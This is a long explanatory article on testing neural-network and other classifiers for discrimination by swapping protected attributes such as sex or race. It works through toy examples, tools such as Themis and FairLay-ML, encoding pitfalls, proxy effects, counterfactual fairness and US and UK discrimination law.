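# Testing Neural Networks for Discrimination by Substituting Protected Features and Words

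## What a substitution test checks

A substitution test checks whether a model's decision about a person depends on that person's sex, race, age or another characteristic that ought to make no difference. The tester takes an input that describes someone, changes only the part that states or signals the characteristic, runs the model on both versions and compares the answers. If a loan model refuses a woman and approves a man whose application is otherwise identical, its decision depended on sex.

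Social scientists have long run this experiment on human employers by sending out matched résumés under different names. It is easier to run on software, because the tester can put the same applicant through the same model as often as needed. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built a tool called Themis that can, for example, run sentencing software on a defendant's record, change only the race, and check whether the recommended sentence changes. A survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), also called *Fairness Testing*, collected 100 papers on the subject and found that 89% had appeared since 2019.

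### What goes into the model and what comes out

A neural network classifier takes numbers as input and outputs a label, using parameters learned from past examples. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard one as its running example. The data are 32,561 rows from a US census, each with 13 attributes, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each attribute is a category coded as an integer, so the network's input is a list of 13 numbers for each person. The list passes through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple fixed function to it, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer gives a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest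 score is the decision.

Sentences vary in length, unlike rows in a table. Software first splits a sentence into tokens (words and punctuation marks, in Zhang and colleagues' setup) and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Their recurrent networks then process the vectors one at a time, keeping a running summary of what came before. Current language models mostly use a different design, the transformer, which also starts from a sequence of token vectors. The output may be a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or more text.

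A protected attribute is a characteristic that a decision should not depend on in the task at hand. The usual candidates come from law. Section 4 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine, including age, sex, race, disability and pregnancy. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open-ended list that also includes language, political opinion, property and birth.

Which attributes count as protected depends on the task at hand. A model that predicts deaths in hospital, for example, should take age into account. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026), a proposal for testing models on hospital records, includes a candidate check that predicted mortality rises when a patient's age is increased by ten years. Someone has to decide which attributes are protected before a substitution test can begin, and the test's results can't settle that question.

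### The definition

Let D be the classifier and x an input. Some of the features of x are protected and the rest are not. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, which is the usual one, x is a *discriminatory instance* of D if there is some possible input x′ such that

- x′ differs from x in at least one protected feature,
- x′ agrees with x on every unprotected feature, and
- D(x′) ≠ D(x).

The two inputs make up a test pair, and the change of decision between them is a flip.

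Under this definition, the input x′ only has to be a permissible combination of values and need not describe a real person. It may differ from x in several protected features at once, so a decision that changes only when sex and race change together still counts. The definition is also symmetric, because if x is a discriminatory instance then so is x′. The definition does not identify either decision as the wrong one. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Invariants* that no single input can violate a requirement of this kind, so a refusal on its own does not prove discrimination.

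Akash and colleagues loosen the middle condition slightly. They allow features that follow logically from the protected one to change along with it, so when "male" becomes "female", "husband" becomes "wife". They take this idea from causal work on counterfactual fairness. The strict version is simpler to start with.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender's network has three inputs: income, years in the current job, and a protected attribute s with the value 0 or 1. It has two hidden units and one score:

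- h1 = max(0, income + s − 3)
- h2 = max(0, years − 2s)
- score = h1 + h2 − 3

The lender approves the loan if the score is above 0.

One applicant has an income of 2 and has been in the job for 4 years. At s = 1, h1 is max(0, 0) = 0 and h2 is max(0, 2) = 2, so the score is −1 and the decision is a refusal. At s = 0, h1 is max(0, −1) = 0 and h2 is 4, so the score is 1 and the decision is an approval. The decision changes when only s changes, so this applicant is a discriminatory instance.

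For an applicant with income 4 and 1 year in the job, the units output 2 and 0 when s = 1, and they output 1 and 1 when s = 0. The score is −1 in both cases. A tester who tried this row would see no effect of s on the score, although s feeds into both units. The table adds two more applicants.

| Income | Years | Score at s = 1 | Score at s = 0 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | approved only at s = 0 |
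| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | refused at both |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | approved only at s = 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 11 | 12 | approved at both |

The reason is the max function. Moving s from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the first unit, but only for people whose income is at least 3. It also subtracts 2 from the second unit, but only for people with at least 2 years. So the effect of s on the score can be negative, zero or positive, depending on the rest of the row. Whether it flips the decision also depends on how close the score already was to 0.

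If income and years each run over the whole numbers from 0 to 6, there are 49 combinations, and 10 of them flip: nine in favour of s = 0 and one in favour of s = 1. A tester who picked five of the 49 at random would have about a 30% chance of missing all ten. Real networks have far more inputs and units, and flips may be much rarer. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adapt a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to say that testing can show that discrimination is present but never that it is absent. A single flip refutes the claim that a model is fair in this sense, but proving the claim requires either testing pairs that cover every possible input or giving a mathematical proof.

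### Scores and tolerances

Many models give a number as their output (a risk score, an interest rate, a probability), and two numbers are rarely identical. The usual remedy is a tolerance ε. Write F(x, z) for the output on unprotected features x and protected features z. Akash and colleagues then count a violation when, for some x and some pair of different protected values z1 and z2,

distance(F(x, z1), F(x, z2)) > ε.

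Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, use essentially the same condition and let the user choose the threshold. In the toy network, the applicant with income 6 and no years in the job has scores of 1 and 0, and the applicant with income 9 and nine years in the job has scores of 11 and 12. The difference is 1 in both cases, but only the first applicant loses a loan because of it. The second gets the loan either way. If ε is below 1, the test flags both applicants, and if ε is 1 or above, it misses the first applicant's changed decision. The score version measures how much the protected attribute moves the output, and the decision version measures whether that movement changes the decision at the current cut-off. It seems sensible to report both where the model gives access to both. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness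 of Neural Network Models*, use one symbol for the network's score and another for the label that a decision rule derives from it.

When the output is text, the tester must also choose how to measure the distance between the two replies. Chen and colleagues list the proxies researchers have used, such as differences in sentiment, politeness or toxicity.

A yes-or-no result per row also doesn't show how severe a violation is. If sex, race and age have 90 possible combinations, each row has 89 counterparts, and a different output for just one of them counts as a violation. Akash and colleagues therefore count how many distinct groups the outputs fall into as the protected values vary. In one network trained on census income data, the outputs for the worst rows they found fell into 19 groups, but only about four of the 2,245 violations were that severe.

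### Why the test needs no correct answers

Testing ordinary software normally requires knowing the correct output. Engineers call the source of that knowledge a test oracle, and many programs don't have one. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. Its past decisions can't serve as the oracle, because they may contain the bias the tester is looking for.

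*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) briefly describes metamorphic testing, the standard way to test a program when the correct outputs are unknown. The tester checks whether the outputs of several runs satisfy a known relation, called a metamorphic relation, rather than whether each output is correct. In the textbook example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for any x, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value.

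In a substitution test, the relation is that both members of a pair get the same decision. This let Galhotra and colleagues automate the whole procedure with Themis, which needs a description of valid inputs and uses the comparison of the two outputs as its oracle.

But the analogy with sines is limited, because the sine identity is a theorem, whereas equal decisions are a norm that someone has chosen for the task. For the hospital model and age, the sensible relation was the opposite one. Agreement is also a weak requirement, since a model can satisfy it by refusing everybody or by making the same bad guess about both members of every pair. A substitution test therefore doesn't measure accuracy, which a tester has to check separately.

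### Individual fairness and group fairness

The norm behind the test is a special case of what Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, set out as individual fairness: similar people should get similar treatment. In their version, M assigns to each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purposes of the task. M is fair if, for every pair of people,

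D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D here is a distance between distributions. The closer two people are, the closer their chances have to be. Dwork and colleagues admit that finding a defensible d is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. A substitution test avoids most of that difficulty by fixing d at 0 for people who differ only in protected attributes and ignoring every other pair. It will not notice if two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar get opposite decisions.

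Even that one assumption about d can be disputed. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and whose less talented ones go into finance, and a majority that does the reverse. An employer who looks only at degree subject, and follows the majority's pattern, picks the less talented members of the minority. A model that used group membership to correct this mistake would produce flips and fail a substitution test, even though it would arguably treat equally talented people more alike. A flip is therefore evidence that the protected attribute affects the decision, but showing that the effect is unjust takes a further argument.

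Group fairness measures compare rates between groups rather than results for pairs of inputs. Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in each group. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among those in each group who merit approval, and equalized odds also requires the same rate of mistaken approvals.

A model can satisfy a group measure and fail the individual one. Suppose the toy lender's applicants come in only two types, income 2 with 4 years and income 6 with 0 years, and each type makes up half of both groups. The lender approves only the first type when s = 0 and only the second when s = 1. Half of each group gets a loan, so statistical parity holds exactly, but changing s would reverse the decision for every applicant.

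A model can also pass a substitution test even if its outcomes differ between groups. Galhotra and colleagues describe a lender that considers only income and savings, in a population where older people have more of both. Changing an applicant's age never changes the decision, but older people get loans at a higher rate. Any deterministic model that does not take the protected attribute as an input passes the strict test, because it receives the same input for both members of each pair. Udeshi and colleagues explain that removing the attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination, because location can act as a proxy for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different parts of a city. Galhotra and colleagues report that Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not explicitly consider race but still left out minority neighbourhoods.

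Galhotra and colleagues prove that, over the set of all possible inputs, the gap between the highest and lowest group approval rates never exceeds the share of inputs that are discriminatory instances. The 49 combinations from the toy network show why. The lender approves 27 of them at s = 0 and 19 at s = 1, a gap of 8 in 49, or 16%. Nine pairs flip in favour of s = 0 and one in favour of s = 1, so the flip rate (the share of pairs that flip) is 10 in 49, or 20%. The one flip in favour of s = 1 cancels one of the other nine when the tester compares approval rates, but adds to them when the tester counts flips. This limit on the gap requires every combination of the other features to occur equally often in each group. Real populations do not meet that condition, which is why the income-and-savings lender can have a gap and no flips. For the same reason, the discriminatory instances found by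 a search cannot be used to estimate how a group fares overall. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) raises this limitation in arguing for statistical tests of group disparities.

### Making the changed copy

The tester must first construct x′. Zhang, Sun and colleagues introduced a tool called DeepFAIT in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (2021). They called changing the protected attribute "straightforward" for structured or text data, where the tester replaces the protected feature or token with another value from a predefined set. They did not consider it straightforward for images, where no input feature holds the attribute (no pixel in a photograph is the person's race), so they used a generative model instead.

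The edit itself is straightforward, whether it changes a 1 to a 0 or "he" to "she". It is much less clear whether it is also straightforward to decide what else should change and to interpret a flip in the model's output. A row in which sex has been changed from male to female may still have "husband" in another column, and a new first name in a job application may suggest a different age or social class as well as a different race.

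## Changing a protected column in a table

In a table, the protected attribute usually has a column of its own, so a tester can build a test pair with a few lines of code:

1. Identify the protected columns.
2. List the values that each one may take.
3. Copy the row in its original form, before any encoding.
4. Set a new value in the protected column of the copy and leave the other columns alone.
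5. Encode the original and the copy exactly as in training.
6. Run the model on both and compare the decisions.
7. Repeat for the remaining values.

One man's row in Zhang and colleagues' census data is [4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 40, 100]. The number in bold is his sex, coded 0 for female and 1 for male. The counterpart row has a 0 there and keeps the other twelve numbers. Their network gave both rows the same label, so his row was not a discriminatory instance. When an attribute has many values, their program tries each in turn and stops at the first one that changes the label.

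A test can go wrong at the first step, choosing which columns count as protected. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses US and UK statutes to choose the protected columns for the same census data: age, sex, race, region and marital status. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, describe a code-editor extension that identifies likely protected columns by matching their names against common terms for sex, race, age, nationality, religion and disability. Marital status is not on that list, so a developer who wants to test it has to add it by hand.

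A column may also not contain what its name suggests. German Credit, a standard test set of 1,000 loan applicants from the 1970s, records sex and marital status in a single column. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that one of the column's codes covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. The original documentation wrongly lists each code as covering one sex only. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) nevertheless splits the column into sex and marital status, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still extracts sex from it. Flipping "sex" in these data may leave the sex unchanged or also change the marital status, so I'd treat published results for sex on German Credit as unreliable.

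### Encoding errors

A network can't take the word "married" as input. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) encodes the census data as 102 numbers, six for continuous features and 96 for one-hot columns.

Race has five values in these data, so it takes five columns. Suppose a person's race is coded (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). A tester who puts a 1 in the third column and forgets to clear the fifth gets (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). No row in the training data has this pattern, because each person has exactly one race code. If the network's decision changes, the tester can't tell whether it reacted to race or to a malformed input. Changing race in the original row before encoding it prevents this mistake.

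The same data also record education twice, as a category and as a number. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* warns that its method can change the number without changing the category. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias* deletes the duplicate column.

Scaling can also lead a tester to enter the wrong value. Networks usually train on standardized numbers, which are calculated by subtracting the column's average from each value and dividing by the column's standard deviation. If the average age in training was 40 and the standard deviation was 10, an age of 30 becomes −1. A tester who enters 60 in the scaled column is therefore testing an age of 640 instead of 60.

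Recomputing the averages on the test data is a less visible mistake. Suppose a tester makes two copies of the test data, sets everybody to female in one and male in the other, and standardizes each copy separately. Sex is constant within each copy, so subtracting the average turns it into 0 for everyone. The two copies are now identical, and the test will find no flips, however much the model depends on sex. To avoid this, the scaler has to keep the averages from the training data.

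Testers also have to decide how to handle missing values. About 7% of the rows in the census data have one, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. In Zhang and colleagues' encoding, the last number in the man's row above is his native country, and 100 means that it is missing. Their search program treats this code as an ordinary number and subtracts 1. The result, 99, is outside the valid range, so the program replaces it with the highest valid code, 39, which assigns a specific country to a man whose country was unknown. If country were the protected attribute, a different prediction for "unknown" and "Mexico" would not show that the model treats two nationalities differently. It seems best to leave the missing-value code out of the list of allowed values, or to report pairs that include it separately.

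Age has dozens of values, and the tester has to choose which ones to try. Galhotra and colleagues define their measures for categories, and suggest splitting a continuous feature into bands, such as under and over 40. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari use all 71 ages in the census data. The choice can change the result. Suppose a model takes age in years and refuses everyone under 25. A tester who uses two bands, with 30 standing for the younger and 50 for the older, will find no flips. If the tester uses nine bands, and 20 stands for one of them, the decision will flip for every applicant the model approves. If the developers sorted ages into bands before training, the tester should use the same bands, since the model can't distinguish ages within a band.

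A simple check catches several of these errors. The tester runs an unchanged copy of the data through the same steps and confirms that the output is identical. If it isn't, something other than the protected attribute is changing the output. A common cause is dropout, which switches off random units during training. The tester must disable it before running the comparison.

### Several attributes at once

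Two sexes, five races and nine age bands give 2 × 5 × 9 = 90 versions of each row, the original plus 89 counterparts. Changing one attribute at a time needs only 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 counterparts, but it misses any decision that changes only when, say, sex and race change together.

Each extra version of a row is another chance to find a different decision. If each of the 89 counterparts had an independent 1% chance of getting a different decision from the original, 59% of rows would have at least one flip. The share would usually be lower because the versions of a row resemble each other. But Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding attributes can never reduce the share of rows that flip, because a row that flips on sex alone still flips when the tester may change both sex and race.

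*Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (2022) reports figures for neural networks trained on standard datasets. COMPAS, the third dataset in the table, contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool had scored for risk of reoffending.

| Training data | Attributes changed | Rows that flip | Gap between group rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
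| Census income | sex | 10.3% | 24.9% |
| Census income | race | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Census income | sex and race | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| German Credit | sex | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| German Credit | age | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| German Credit | sex and age | 17.2% | 13.3% |
| COMPAS | sex | 7.6% | 22.7% |
| COMPAS | race | 2.8% | 15.1% |
| COMPAS | sex and race | 8.3% | 30.1% |

On the census data, the figure for sex and race together is higher than for either alone but lower than their sum, so at least 4% of rows must flip on either one. A model with 17.9% on two attributes is therefore not necessarily worse than a model with 11.7% on one. A flip figure means little without the list of attributes and values behind it. (When answers vary from run to run, comparing many groups also calls for a statistical correction.)

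Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari use far more than 90 versions. Their census test covers 71 ages, five races, two sexes and 42 values for native country, which makes 29,820 combinations. They report discrimination in 96% of 500 test rows and conclude that the model changes its prediction for nearly everyone.

I don't think their measure supports that conclusion. The tool averages the model's probability over all the versions of a row and computes the entropy of that average, which is 0 bits if the average is 0% or 100% and 1 bit if it is 50%. It flags the row if the entropy is above 0.1. But the average can be close to 50% even when the protected attributes have no effect. A network that gave exactly 50% to every version of a row would get the maximum score. Something like this seems to have happened on German Credit, where the tool flagged all 200 test rows, although the lowest probability among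 a row's versions was on average 94% of the highest. Counting how often the decision changes between versions avoids this problem.

### Themis and the causal discrimination score

Themis, a tool by Galhotra and colleagues, was the first to generate such tests automatically and use them to measure discrimination. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari credit it with starting the line of research that includes their own tool.

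The *causal discrimination score* for a set of protected attributes is the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory instances, which are inputs where some change to those attributes changes the output. The score is called "causal" because the experiment changes the software's inputs and observes the effect on its output. The term doesn't imply any theory of how sex or race affects a person's other characteristics.

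For an attribute with two values, the score equals the flip rate, so the toy lender in the previous section scores 20%. With more values, the two can differ. If one of a row's 89 counterparts gets a different decision, the row counts in full towards the score, but only one of its 89 pairs counts towards the flip rate.

Nobody can run a realistic model on every possible input, so Themis estimates the score from a random sample. It picks a value for each feature at random, with every value equally likely, and runs the model. Then it tries other values of the protected attributes until the output changes or no values remain. After r rows, of which a share p have flipped, the margin of error is

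z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ r),

where z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Themis stops once the margin is below a limit that the user sets.

Solving for r gives the sample size. The tester doesn't know p in advance, and p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so the worst case for a margin of one percentage point is

r = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² = 9,604 rows.

If the true score is 10%, about 3,460 rows are enough. This number does not depend on how many possible inputs there are, which is why sampling is practical. But each row may need up to 90 runs of the model, or 864,360 runs for the full sample of 9,604 rows. That many runs would be quick on a small network but expensive on a large model billed per request.

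A margin of one percentage point is also too coarse for rare flips. Even if none of 9,604 rows flips, the true score could still be about 0.03%, which would affect 3,000 people in a system that handles ten million applications. The stopping rule can also end the test too early. If no row has flipped yet, p and the calculated margin are both 0, which would end the test almost immediately, so Themis collects a minimum number of rows before it checks the margin. With a minimum of 100, a model with a true score of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no flips and ending the test there.

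Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 decision programs trained on the census and German Credit data, 12 of which used published methods for avoiding discrimination. One of these 12, a decision tree designed to be fair with respect to sex, had a gap of only 0.52% between the sexes in the rate of favourable decisions, but changing the sex altered its output for 11.27% of inputs (its causal score). The tree favoured men for some inputs and women for others, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the overall rates. Its causal score for race was 38.4%. Another program, with no protection built in, had a causal score of 0.05% for race alone and 98.1% for race and country together. These numbers are estimates from samples. In a few cases the gap is more than one percentage point larger than the causal score, which is impossible for exact values, so differences of that size don't mean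 much.

### Possible inputs and real rows

Drawing every value with equal probability produces many people who don't exist, such as teenagers with thirty years of experience. The resulting score measures discrimination across the software's whole range of inputs. A bank may care more about discrimination against its own customers. Galhotra and colleagues call a score on such a subset *apparent* discrimination, and Themis can compute it from rows that the user supplies.

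The two can differ a lot. Six of the toy lender's ten flips occur among people with an income of 2 or less and four or five years in the job. If nobody with an income below 3 applies, and the remaining combinations are equally common, the share falls from 20% to 14%. If half of all applicants come from that low-income group, the share is at least 50%.

Real rows also preserve the links between features, which affect group rates. In the table above, the COMPAS network has a gap of 15.1% between races, but changing the race alters only 2.8% of its decisions. As the previous section explained, the gap could not exceed 2.8% without these links, so most of it must come from other features that differ between the races in the records.

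I'd start with real rows, because they show how many people are affected, and then sample the whole range to find problems future applicants might run into. The sample-size formula works for both if the tester draws the rows at random.

### When the model never receives the column

As the previous section explained, a model that never receives the protected column passes the test even if another column acts as a proxy. Chen and colleagues nevertheless include omitting the column as a separate definition of fairness, called "fairness through unawareness".

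Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 600 have the experience the job requires. Whether or not they have the experience, 80% of applicants in group A live in the north of the city, compared with 20% in group B. The employer's model uses experience and postcode, and shortlists experienced people from the north.

The model shortlists 48% of group A (480 people) and 12% of group B (120 people), although the groups are equally qualified. Changing the group in all 2,000 rows flips no decisions. Changing the postcode instead would flip the decisions for all 1,200 experienced applicants, but that only shows that the model uses postcodes. To see that this hurts group B, the tester has to compare the groups' shortlisting rates, which requires a record of each applicant's group.

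A model that receives the protected column can also discriminate mainly through proxies. In Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's census network, a standard method for dividing a prediction among the input features gave race almost no weight (0.010, against 0.891 for years of education). Yet one racial group received favourable predictions at only 56% of the other group's rate. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suspect that race acts through correlated features.

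US employment law has a separate rule for each kind of evidence. Section 703(a) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A flip is relevant evidence because it shows that the same applicant would have got a different answer with a different sex or race, although courts usually also ask about intent. Section 703(k), which Congress added in 1991, covers disparate impact. An employer can be liable for a practice that produces unequal group rates, even without intent, unless the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The postcode model would pass a flip test but still be open to such a claim. The federal government is now retreating from the second rule. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*,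 reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional, and that liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. These actions do not repeal section 703(k), because only Congress can do that. In the UK, sections 13 and 19 of the Equality Act 2010 draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

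A substitution test can detect some proxies if the tester lets them change along with the protected attribute. Akash and colleagues demonstrate this on a small hiring program that receives only an applicant's years of experience and the rank of their college, where 1 is the best. Apart from a special rule for top colleges, the program subtracts the rank from the years and hires anyone with a result above −5. Changing only the ethnicity can't alter its decisions. But in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group worsens a person's college rank by five places. An applicant from outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th scores −3 and is hired. If the same applicant belonged to the group, their college would rank 21st, and they would score −8 and be rejected. When the researchers adjusted the rank in this way, the decision changed in 2,250 of 30,000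 pairs, or 7.5%. They knew the size of the shift because it is part of the simulation, but a tester with real applicants would have to estimate it.

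## Adjusting the columns that depend on the protected one

The hiring program specified how ethnicity affects college rank, so the researchers knew how far to move the rank, but real data come without such rules. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a census row for a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose "relationship" entry is "Husband". The paper's model predicted that he earned more than $50,000. When the researchers changed only his sex, the prediction dropped below $50,000. But the changed row described a female husband, and the census data contain practically none. When they also changed "Husband" to "Wife", the prediction went back above $50,000.

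Relationship is a dependent feature, meaning its plausible values vary with the protected attribute. The man's row is a discriminatory instance under the strict definition, but Yu and colleagues count it as a false positive.

That label describes this man's result better than it describes the model as a whole. His prediction fell when the sex code changed and rose when "Husband" became "Wife", so the two effects seem to have cancelled out. An unmarried man has no "Husband" value to change, so if changing the sex code also lowers his prediction, no second change will offset the drop.

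### How often a plain flip misleads

FairLay-ML generates test pairs in much the same way as Themis and lets the user edit them by hand. Its developers used it to estimate how often changing sex alone gives the wrong answer. They picked 100 census test cases at random, changed whatever other columns they thought a natural counterpart needed, and compared the verdicts. They report a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. With 100 cases, only one set of counts fits those percentages:

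| | Flip after adjustment | No flip after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip on sex alone | 37 | 10 |
| No flip on sex alone | 14 | 39 |

Changing sex alone wrongly flagged 10 of the 49 cases in the right-hand column and missed 14 of the 51 in the other column, so the two methods disagreed about 24 cases.

The sample is too small to estimate the error rates precisely. The 95% intervals run from about 12% to 34% for false positives and from 17% to 41% for false negatives. The developers judged correctness by their own sense of what a natural row looks like. They checked one attribute in one dataset, and their tool supports decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression, but not neural networks.

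The rates can't hold for every model either. A test that wrongly flags 20.4% of harmless rows will produce flips in at least 20.4% of all rows, but changing sex flipped only 10.3% of rows for the census network in the previous section. The check still shows that the choice of which other columns to change can reverse a verdict in either direction.

Yu and colleagues also asked 17 students to build counterparts themselves. Each student took the row of a man with a favourable prediction, changed the sex to female, and could change up to seven features to find a version that the model would reject. Nine students succeeded, making between two and seven changes. Other students then gave 12 assessments of these nine rows. They judged the row realistic in all 12, but in six they said it had moved too far from the original, for example because the education level had changed.

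The exercise reveals little about the model, because someone allowed to change seven features to get a rejection can often get one even if sex has no effect. The students' disagreements are more informative. Some thought a separated person could still be recorded as a husband or wife. Others objected that someone with a different country of origin was no longer a close match.

### Three answers

A tester can change only the protected attribute, which is a plain flip. Alternatively, the tester can use written rules to also change whatever consistency requires, or use a causal model to also change everything the attribute would have influenced.

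*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) illustrates the choice of comparator with an invented tenure case. A university grants tenure purely on the number of publications. It turns down Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, and promotes Vincent, who has 18. Clara complains of sex discrimination. She is a mother, and research on academics suggests that parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's. If Clara would have published 18 papers as a man, her proper comparator is Vincent, and her complaint looks much stronger than it does when she is compared with Mike. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that choosing a comparator involves a judgement about what makes two people similar, whether or not the tester notices making it. They don't claim that either comparator is the right one.

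A plain flip changes only the protected column, so any change in the output must come from that column. It also needs no theory of how the protected feature affects the other columns. But it can create inconsistent rows, such as a woman listed as a husband. A network's output on a row unlike anything in its training data may be close to arbitrary, and a difference found there may never affect a real applicant.

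Consistency rules, such as the one Akash and colleagues use to turn "husband" into "wife", fix the most obvious cases. They are short, and other people can read and dispute them. They don't help when the link between two columns is a matter of degree, as it is between sex and height. A woman who is 190 cm tall is unusual but not impossible, so a consistency rule can't determine whether or how to change a tall man's height when his sex changes. These rules also leave Clara's 12 papers unchanged.

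### Computing what would have been different

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out the causal answer in full. They start from a structural causal model, which consists of a graph with arrows from each variable to those it influences, and an equation for each variable. The equations also contain background variables, which stand for relevant facts about a person that the data leave out. To compute a person's counterpart, the tester takes three steps:

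1. Infer the background variables from the person's actual row.
2. Set the protected attribute to its new value.
3. Recompute everything downstream of the attribute, keeping the background variables as they were.

One of their examples concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness, X the redness of the car on a numerical scale, and Y the cost of the driver's claims. With numbers chosen for illustration, the equations are

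- X = 2A + U
- Y = 100U

The insurer knows A and X but can't observe U. If a driver from the group has a car with a redness of 5, the first step gives U = 5 − 2 = 3. The second step sets A to 0, and the third gives X = 0 + 3 = 3. Outside the group, the same driver would have had the same driving style but a car with a redness of 3.

Suppose two insurers each fit a linear price to past claims by least squares, one using only redness and the other using redness and race. If half of all drivers belong to the group and U has a variance of 1, the first insurer's price is 50X and the second's is 100X − 200A, ignoring any fixed charge.

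| Pricing rule | Actual price | Price after a plain flip | Price after causal adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50X (ignores race) | 250 | 250 | 150 |
| 100X − 200A (uses race) | 300 | 500 | 300 |

The insurer that ignores race passes the plain flip but fails after causal adjustment, because it charges this driver 100 more for a taste in cars that has nothing to do with accidents. The insurer that uses race fails the plain flip by 200 but passes after causal adjustment, because it subtracts exactly the part of the redness that comes from race, which leaves 100U. Kusner and colleagues prove that the same reversal happens in any linear model with these arrows.

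Different arrows would change the result. Suppose discrimination elsewhere in society also raised group members' claims by 40, so that Y = 100U + 40A. The second insurer's method would then produce the price 100X − 160A, so the driver would pay 340 and the counterpart outside the group would pay 300.

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute value a, every prediction y and every other value a′,

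P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ means "recomputed with A set to a′". The definition uses probabilities because a row often doesn't determine the background variables exactly, so the first step yields a range of values, some more likely than others. The definition implies that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't influence, but in many problems few or no columns meet that condition.

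"Counterfactual Fairness" tested its definition on survey data about 21,790 US law students. It assumed that a student's unobserved knowledge, race and sex all influence exam scores and grades, and then recomputed the students' records with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the first-year grades predicted by a model that used every column and, to a lesser extent, those predicted by a model that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions, because the estimated links between sex and the scores were very weak. Two counterfactually fair models were somewhat less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.873 for the model that used every column. These fairness comparisons all assume that the causal model is correct.

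### When the two tests disagree about a loan

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, found the same kind of disagreement on a larger scale, using simulated loan applications. Their bank bases its decisions on salary and account balance, not gender, so flipping gender alone can't change any decision. But being a woman lowers both salary and balance in the simulation, so the adjusted test raises them when it changes a woman to a man. For example, one rejected woman earns 35,000, and her male counterpart earns 50,796. With this adjustment, 376 of the 1,712 women (22%) go from rejection to acceptance. Alvarez and Ruggieri deliberately built the bias against women into the data, so the 22% is a result of their equations and can't be taken as an estimate for any real bank.

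A single pair can also mislead if the applicant is close to the cut-off. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore compare the rejection rates of two neighbourhoods: the 15 women most similar to the applicant and the 15 most similar men. They found 55 cases of possible discrimination when they looked for men who resembled the applicant as she was, and 288, including all of those 55, when they looked for men who resembled her male counterpart. Of the 376 women whose own decision changed, 241 had a statistically significant difference between their neighbourhoods.

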